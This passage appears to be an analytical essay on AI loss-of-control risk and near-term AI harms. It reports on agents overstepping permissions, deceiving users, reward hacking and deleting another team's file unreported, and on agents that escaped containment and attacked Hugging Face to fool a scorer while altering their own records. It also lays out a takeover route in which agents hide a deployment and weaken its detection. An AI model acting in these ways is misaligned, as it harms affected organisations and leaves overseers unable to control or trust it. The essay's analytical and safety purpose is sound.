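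Some researchers have tried to put the argument on firmer ground with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define the power of a situation *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the total reward an agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts perfectly, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

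Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and stay in any one of three positions, and the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned at random to these four outcomes. An option's power is the average of the best reward it makes available. Shutdown has a power of 2.5, while the room has a power of 3.75. Shutdown gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so a patient agent does best by avoiding it in the other three quarters of cases. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

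Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. He also thinks the result depends on how the agent's environment is divided into positions. In his example, shutdown is replaced with nine linked positions in a "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. The top reward now falls in Dreamland three quarters of the time, so the same reasoning predicts that most agents will enter and stay. If that is true, the danger is easy to fix. If a clever agent would instead see that the nine positions amount to the same thing, then counting positions is a poor way to predict how agents behave. In any case, the result concerns random reshufflings of an agent's goals, whereas an agent acts on the goals it has.

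The best reply drops the counting argument and looks at training, which doesn't assign goals at random. Developers reward systems for completing tasks, and where extra access helps, training can strengthen the habit of seeking it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly often looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behavior. GPT-4o's good answer to a moral dilemma is weak evidence of what an agent will do halfway through a hard task. In July 2026, one OpenAI agent noted in its reasoning that attacking another company was "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution", and the attack went ahead.

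This reply makes it plausible that AI systems will acquire more access than people have allowed. It doesn't show that they would then disempower humanity, so Thorstad's objection stands on that point. But loss of control requires less than that. People could be unable to stop a system just because it pursued its task too persistently.

### An inspection of four companies

Before the July incident, METR tried to find out whether agents inside AI companies could already slip out of control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI.

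METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a "rogue deployment", which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

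The evidence for a "motive" is less sinister than the word suggests. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

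The danger was limited partly because agents were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting an adversary's moves than at programming. The models also had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which let monitoring software read their plans. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and defeated the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the scheme almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they could read a model's reasoning. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors in the same way. This protection may not last. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

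The companies had some influence over what METR published. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. The companies could also redact anything, although METR would have flagged any redaction that mattered greatly to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central. These arrangements are more likely to have made the report too mild than too alarming. METR expected the limits to weaken, and wrote that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months.

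### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing measurements of a milder kind of misbehaviour. The "reward hacking" test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. As Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

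| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test is small, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

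Some of the most capable models cheat least, so cheating doesn't simply rise with capability. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating when they try, including the companies whose models cheat most.

Low rates on ordinary tasks may not carry over to harder ones, though. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has found cheating in all its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, cheating means using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 12.6% of 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and many of the models would not admit to cheating afterwards.

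Telling models not to cheat helps, but evidently doesn't always overcome the pressure to succeed. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated 33% of the time. The strictest instructions, which listed the banned behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before.

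### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant to keep many of these agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but over the following weeks they found ways to exchange messages and get online. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They fixed the security problems they had found and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several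 such signs.

The test behind the break-in was ExploitGym, which requires an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it had left off some of the safeguards it uses in released products. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

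*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and the safety group Redwood Research into what the agents did. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up a new message board. Within about four hours, agents had found a way to work out the answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. But they had also read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the answer, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. About 1,200 agents took part in the wider effort, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to look for information about the scorer.

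They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their results.

The damage was modest compared with what the agents could reach. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and keys to several of its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and no sign of tampering with the public models. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents had seen was solutions to test tasks, in five datasets. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police.

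From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It linked the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement the day after. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That limit excluded the warning signs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own network, and how well the safeguards worked.

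### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and began tightening security across its research systems. In August, it said it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The new monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

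According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring system has to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

Containment soon failed again, though less seriously. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says that frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It is encouraging that OpenAI halted its most valuable work over a limited breach, but the company had failed to keep a model offline just after rebuilding its defences following a public embarrassment.

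Other organisations have had similar trouble. In September, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counted three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions. One happened during AISI's safety tests and involved agents based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages.

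### Over-persistence or lost control?

The agents in the July incident may have been trying much too hard to pass a test. In its first statement, quoted in Alspach (2026), *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, OpenAI said that the models went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than usual, no good way to give up, and tasks that may have had no solution. Moody thinks the word "rogue" is unhelpful because it treats the agents like people. The security specialist Cris Thomas also blames the people involved. He told Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, that "the AI didn't rent the servers" or decide to keep running after the warnings.

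Cotra, who took part in the independent inquiry, sees the incident as closer to a small case of lost control. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that she had expected to find a few agents stealing answers but found hundreds running research projects that outlasted any single agent. Some agents tried to alter the records of their own actions. She says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

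Nobody has a way to measure that percentage, and the hardest steps may remain. Still, the two readings are more compatible than they sound. The first is mainly about why the agents acted, and the second is about what people could do while they acted, so agents could escape supervision even if their reason for acting was silly. Thomas is right that OpenAI is responsible, but that doesn't show that it was in control.

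If over-persistence explains the whole episode, the behaviour should mostly disappear when agents can report, without penalty, that a task looks impossible. OpenAI could rerun the test with only that change. 93% of the discussed tasks came from the unsolved group, which suggests that the change would greatly reduce the behaviour.

The July evidence on how agents behave when cheating can't benefit their own task also favours Cotra. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Others volunteered to end their own runs early so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have volunteered to stop, nor would one with the strong drive to keep running that the simplest version of instrumental convergence predicts. The agents seem to have picked up goals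 from one another, and the group's project continued even though individual agents gave up their part in it.

This also limits what cheating rates can show, because a test that scores each run separately doesn't measure how misbehaviour spreads. At Gray Swan's 0.8% rate, about ten of 1,200 agents would cheat if each acted independently. But in July, one agent's message was enough to start a board that more than fifty others joined within hours.

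The most important difference would be in how agents treat people who try to stop them. Greenblatt reports that the July agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, and that their efforts to disguise cheating were aimed at the automatic scorer. This favours the milder reading, although altered records could also mislead a human reviewer, whatever the reason for altering them. If agents had recognised an investigation and hidden from it, or kept their access after the test had ended, over-persistence would not be enough to explain their behaviour. The inquiry did not cover the days when OpenAI discovered the agents and shut them down, when such behaviour would have been easiest to see.

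On the published evidence, OpenAI lost oversight of its agents for eleven days but kept the ability to stop them. That fits METR's conclusion from the spring that agents could start something unauthorised but could not withstand a determined investigation. However, that conclusion depends on someone investigating, and OpenAI was not doing so for most of the eleven days.

### What a lasting loss of control would take

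A system that escaped control permanently would need to hide from people who were actively looking for it. The July agents were conspicuous. They caused an outage, interfered with one another and left tens of thousands of messages behind. Cotra thinks they could easily have been sneakier had they focused on fooling human investigators, but no system has yet shown that it can evade a serious search.

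It would also need computing power that people could not take away. The July agents gained footholds on other companies' servers, but the models behind them ran on OpenAI's machines, in evaluations that OpenAI could end. A large model needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, and somebody normally notices who is using them. To keep running after people discovered it, a system would need hardware whose owners could not find it or would not switch it off.

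A lasting takeover would also need agents that kept working toward the same unauthorised end across different tasks, even after the company replaced one model with the next. The July agents kept up a shared project for days, longer than many individual runs lasted, but the project was about getting through ExploitGym. It gave them no obvious reason to do anything after the test ended.

Cotra describes one way these gaps could close together. Agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They recruit newer models as the company builds them, and those models hide the deployment better. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its research and operations to AI systems, and governments and armies come to depend on them too. In late August 2026, she thought frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

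Agents wouldn't need to find their own chips on this route, because the company would supply them without knowing what they were for. But every later model would have to join in, and the company's investigators would have to keep missing the deployment as it grew. No known case comes near that. Of the steps involved, agents have come closest to the first. A company can't count on an outage or a clumsy attack to reveal a hidden deployment, so its staff would have to search for one before they had any reason to suspect it existed.

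## What the spread of earlier technologies suggests

Cotra's route to a lasting takeover depends on companies, governments and armies handing more and more of their work to AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect this to take decades, with people staying in charge throughout. Their reasons, set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), come largely from the history of technology.

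They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that its effects will arrive gradually, and that people can and should keep control of it. They still consider it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that the effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so a new proof or benchmark record does not refute their view.

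### Why each stage is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages, each slowed by something different. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products. Diffusion is the wider process in which use grows and organisations, habits and laws change to fit.

Invention slows down when researchers concentrate on the same ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and have now built on the transformer for most of the last ten years. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but more papers may not speed up invention. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations and found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more.

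Innovation is slow when a product has to learn from the real world. Within hours, DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and therefore better data. But their development has taken over two decades because their mistakes can kill people.

Bad experiences slow adoption. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting infections that doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether they will commit another crime, and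 found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Diffusion is usually the slowest stage, and their main example is the electrification of factories.

### Forty years to electrify a factory

The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors supplied about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David studied the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

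A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove its machines through long overhead shafts and belts. Steam was cheaper than electricity at first, according to Noahpinion's *The triumph of electromagnetism over thermodynamics*. When owners switched, many put an electric motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's paper, writes that this brought almost no measurable gain. From the mid-1890s until about 1920, factories usually had one motor for each group of machines.

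The large gains came when manufacturers gave every machine its own small motor. They could then do without the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this required new buildings, new training and new ways of running the shop floor, which each industry had to work out by trial and error. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) points out that a new technology can seem to lower productivity at this stage, because firms are spending money on learning and rebuilding before they produce any more.

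Steam took even longer to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

David's comparison has been right once. In 1990, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. David replied that these economists were about as far in time from the first microprocessors as an observer in 1900 was from the first power stations. American productivity growth picked up about five years later.

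These three delays are roughly 60, 40 and 25 years. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect another forty-year wait. The lengths also depend on the starting date. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, counts from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s and gets nearly half a century for electricity. For AI, one could count from ChatGPT in 2022, the transformer in 2017 or the neural networks of the 1950s, and the choice greatly changes the estimate of how much of the wait is over.

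### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is separate from their argument about speed. They distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have almost the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but vastly more power because of better tools and knowledge. Many who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to prevent AI systems from gaining that power.

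They would do this with methods that engineers already use and that don't require knowing the system's goals. An operator can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs like those that stock exchanges introduced after the "flash crash" of 2010. The operator can also use a simpler, more reliable AI to monitor a more capable one.

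They expect market forces to help keep AI safe. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate the customer. The self-driving company Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and shut down. They think that if a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would stop using it long before they let it run a factory.

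The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor see risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", but OpenAI had not deployed the agents that carried out the attack. No customer had decided to trust them, and the victim was a different company. Still, the incident supports the methods Narayanan and Kapoor favor. Tighter limits on access and better monitoring could have stopped the agents whatever their goals were, and OpenAI turned to such measures afterwards.

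Their own account of diffusion raises a second problem. They want most defences to sit outside the AI model, in better-protected infrastructure and stricter security at the organisations an attacker might target. But those organisations adopt new technology slowly, while an AI agent can exploit a weakness the day it discovers it. As an example of slow adoption, the newsletter's guide cites air traffic control, which still runs on equipment from the mid-twentieth century. The caution that keeps a hospital from letting AI make medical decisions may also keep it from replacing its old computers.

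*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes the distinction between intelligence and power. It argues that intelligence may not be enough for power, but it helps, which is why powerful people hire physicists. The reply also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not be more intelligent than people who work with AI, because this counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in the people who use it. Garry Kasparov made a claim like theirs about chess after losing to a computer in 1997. For years, a human and a computer together beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer improved the play.

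Narayanan and Kapoor answer that chess rewards fast calculation but most work doesn't. They think trained people in many fields are already close to the best possible performance, because the remaining errors are due to chance. For instance, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections. The year's proofs show that people were nowhere near such a limit in mathematics. But a computer can check answers in mathematics, as it can in chess, so the proofs are weak evidence about elections or the law.

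### What Narayanan said in Seoul

The original essay discusses recursive self-improvement only briefly, and the guide says that AI researchers are "nowhere close" to it. Narayanan gave self-improvement much more attention in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July 2026. The transcript is AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

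He said that the normal technology framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of one. But he also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. These claims are compatible because he separates four achievements that people often treat as one: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that can do most paid work, and superintelligence. He thinks that reaching one would not automatically bring about any of the others.

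A company that announces self-improving AI might mean only that its system tried thousands of small changes to a model and kept the ones that worked, as AutoML did years ago. At the other extreme, it might mean that the system has replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI. Narayanan expects the near-term version to make models faster and more efficient, because a computer can check those things, but not to make them creative, because nobody knows how to test creativity properly.

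Better models alone would not transform the economy either. Narayanan thinks existing AI could already transform it over a couple of decades. The obstacles are unreliability, regulation, and knowledge that professionals have never written down. He estimates that coding was about a third of the work in software before AI, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI reduced coding time to zero and changed nothing else, a project would go only 1.5 times as fast. Even if a superintelligence devised a cure for cancer, the treatment would still need clinical trials, which can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

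Narayanan's argument works well for jobs and medicine, but it is much weaker on loss of control. A cancer drug has to be tested on patients in clinical trials, whereas an AI system would need mainly computers to copy itself or break into a network.

His first claim is also conditional, so if self-improvement could cause a discontinuity, the framework can't be used as evidence that it won't. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that AI probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic doesn't establish a discontinuity, but "nowhere close" is harder to defend now than it was in 2025.

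### A billion users

The most obvious objection to the comparison with electricity is that AI is software, so nobody has to rewire a building to use it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and less than four years later OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed a popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They noted that ChatGPT had apparently added only another 100 million over the following year, so growth had slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. Growth later picked up again, and ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

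Their better answer is that having access to a tool is different from reorganising work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. All these figures are old by the standards of AI and predate the widespread use of coding agents.

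*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests social media, search engines and smartphones as fairer comparisons, because they spread in years rather than decades. These comparisons seem right for people using AI in their own time. They are less convincing for hospitals and law firms, which could let staff carry smartphones without changing who is responsible for a decision.

Medicine shows both fast and slow adoption. *Clinical Domain* reports that three quarters of American health systems had at least one AI application by 2026, up from 59% a year earlier. American regulators have cleared more than 1,200 AI medical devices, but *The deployment has already happened* describes a Stanford and Harvard audit of how many are routinely used by the hospitals that bought them. Regulation is also patchier than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), federal oversight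 doesn't extend to wellness apps or to many of the systems that advise doctors, so a chatbot that offers mental health support can reach millions of people without anyone proving it is safe.

So far, the economy as a whole has behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) observed in May that growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Thompson added that the number and pay of even radiologists, whose jobs had seemed particularly exposed, were rising.

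### Where Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree

But the people who expect an intelligence explosion also predicted little economic change by this point. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. When he debated Narayanan in June 2025, in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), Narayanan said that the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025. Kokotajlo agreed, because in his scenario rapid progress happens inside the AI companies before the economy changes. Slow adoption so far is therefore not evidence for either view over the other.

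Kokotajlo summed up his disagreement with Narayanan as two separate points, and Narayanan accepted the summary. Narayanan doubts that superintelligence will come soon, and he doubts it would transform the economy quickly if it did.

Kokotajlo thought that a fully automated economy might take about a year. He noted that SpaceX gets things done perhaps five times as fast as Boeing, and that the United States converted its car factories to build aircraft during the Second World War. He argued that superintelligent managers with political backing should be faster still. Narayanan replied that people had once expected the internet to make office work ten times as productive because it saved a trip to the library, but looking things up was only one of many steps in the work. The history of electrification supports Narayanan's view. Wartime conversion is an exception, although it depended on a government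 willing to override almost all other priorities.

The first point matters more for loss of control, and history supports Narayanan less on it. He argued that most tasks are like writing, where more computing soon stops helping, but he made an exception for "AI research itself, which is a purely computational problem", and that is the field where a self-improvement loop would run. In a keynote a year later, he partly took back the exception by stressing how much of research a computer can't check.

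Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that *AI 2027* assumes a company can develop superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think inventors need constant feedback from people who use their products. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption outside AI companies would also slow AI's self-improvement. But AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own tools, so they can get much of that feedback internally. The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic suggests that such a company can reorganise its work in little more than a year, without having to persuade customers or satisfy a regulator.

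The two men also disagree about politics. Kokotajlo accepts that capability differs from power, but expects the two to go together in practice. He thinks companies with superintelligent systems would tell governments that China was about to deploy its own, and governments would give in. Narayanan thinks voters, who are already wary of AI, would refuse. He and Kapoor point out that regulation ended earlier races to cut corners on safety in industries including meatpacking, mining and aviation. However, their essay leaves out military AI, where the pressure Kokotajlo describes would probably be strongest.

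Near the end, Kokotajlo asked what would happen if very powerful AI did arrive by the end of 2027. Narayanan said he would have been "massively wrong on the timelines", and that if research on control had not sped up as well, "we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic with another 15 years to prepare. Much of their disagreement about the danger therefore comes from disagreeing about when such AI will arrive.

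### Technologies that do research

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to make most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. The spread of earlier technologies can't test this prediction because none of them improved themselves, a point Thompson makes about cars.

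Some inventions have sped up research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, and growth returned to normal once everyone had one. The dynamo kept growth higher for much longer because it led to many other inventions. The microscope also had a lasting effect because it improved the process of discovery.

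The microscope is the closest of these precedents, but it didn't add to the number of biologists. In the growth model of AI research, it would raise the constant *c*, which sets how much researchers get done. AI that does research adds to *R*, the research effort, and adds more each time it improves. Steam engines, motors and computers never did this without people, so their history doesn't show whether such a loop would take off.

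Given that absence, the case for or against an explosion has to rest on other evidence, such as measurements of how quickly ideas in AI get harder to find. History is still a good guide to how quickly the loop could get what it needs from the outside world. More chips require factories, power stations and planning permission, which have historically taken a long time. If AI researchers can't make much progress without more chips, these delays will limit self-improvement too. They wouldn't hold back a company that could make a lot of progress with the chips it already had.

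## The record of harm from AI in use today

Critics who want attention on the damage AI does now base their case on things that have already happened, so they don't need a growth model or a forecast. Near-term harms are those that existing AI systems already cause or are about to cause, such as discrimination, fraud, false information and lost work. The evidence for them is uneven. Investigators sometimes have the actual image or conversation, but with lost work it is often hard to tell whether AI was the cause or was only used as an excuse.

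### Hiring, policing and benefits

Software that ranks job applicants learns from past text and decisions, and can pick up the prejudices in them. This can happen even when the data doesn't list anyone's race or age, because a name or a graduation year can reveal them.

Employers often point out that a person makes the final choice. In 2025, Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington tested that safeguard by having 528 people choose between job applicants with advice from a simulated AI. With no advice or neutral advice, people picked white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the advice favoured one group, people favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. The researchers chose how biased the advice was, so they could attribute the change to it, but the experiment doesn't measure how biased the products on sale are.

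A lawsuit against the software company Workday may provide some evidence on whether AI hiring software discriminates. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and was turned down every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying. In May 2025, a federal judge let him pursue a claim of age discrimination on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday, which denies discriminating, told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period at issue, but nobody knows how many of those rejections were unfair.

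Auditors in Chicago (2021) and New York (2024) examined microphones that alert police to gunfire. Officers found no evidence of a shooting after 87% to 91% of the alerts. Some of those alerts may have been right, since a shooting doesn't always leave evidence. But each alert sends out armed officers who expect to meet a gunman, and Chicago had put the microphones mainly in Black and Latino districts.

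In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to score benefit claims for the risk of fraud or error, and the model counted not being a Dutch citizen as a risk factor. Officials demanded full repayment from tens of thousands of families, often over minor mistakes, and the government resigned as a result in January 2021. Harsh rules and the officials who applied them caused most of the harm, but those officials used the model's scores to help choose whom to investigate.

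### Fraud and sexual imagery

Generative AI makes it cheap to imitate a person. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about 25 million dollars to fraudsters after a video call in which every colleague on screen was an AI-generated fake.

Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI for 2024. Most of these frauds existed before generative AI. AI presumably makes them cheaper to commit and more convincing, but the total can't show by how much, because it doesn't separate out losses involving AI and victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote the message that fooled them.

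The cause of harm is much clearer with AI-generated sexual images, which would not exist without the software. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million.

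The sample is large enough to give a reliable total, although the estimate for children rests on only about a hundred images and could be off by a fifth. The definition is a bigger concern because it included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. The group also didn't examine the users' requests, so some of the 3 million images may have shown people who had agreed to be depicted that way.

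The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts check each item they count, confirmed 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Some of that rise could come from analysts looking harder, but surely not most of it.

### People who confide in chatbots

A chatbot is available all night and tends to agree with its user, partly because developers train it on ratings from people who like agreement. Its safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation, as OpenAI admitted in 2025. Someone in distress may therefore get encouragement when a friend would have objected or called for help.

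In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company used software to sort conversations and warned that such rare ones are hard to count.

The estimate measures distress among users, not harm done by the chatbot. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal, and talking to a chatbot may have helped some of them. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots.

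Individual cases suggest different ways the harm might happen. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The main worry in her case is that confiding in the chatbot helped her hide these thoughts from other people. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit alleging more direct harm. A California man with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

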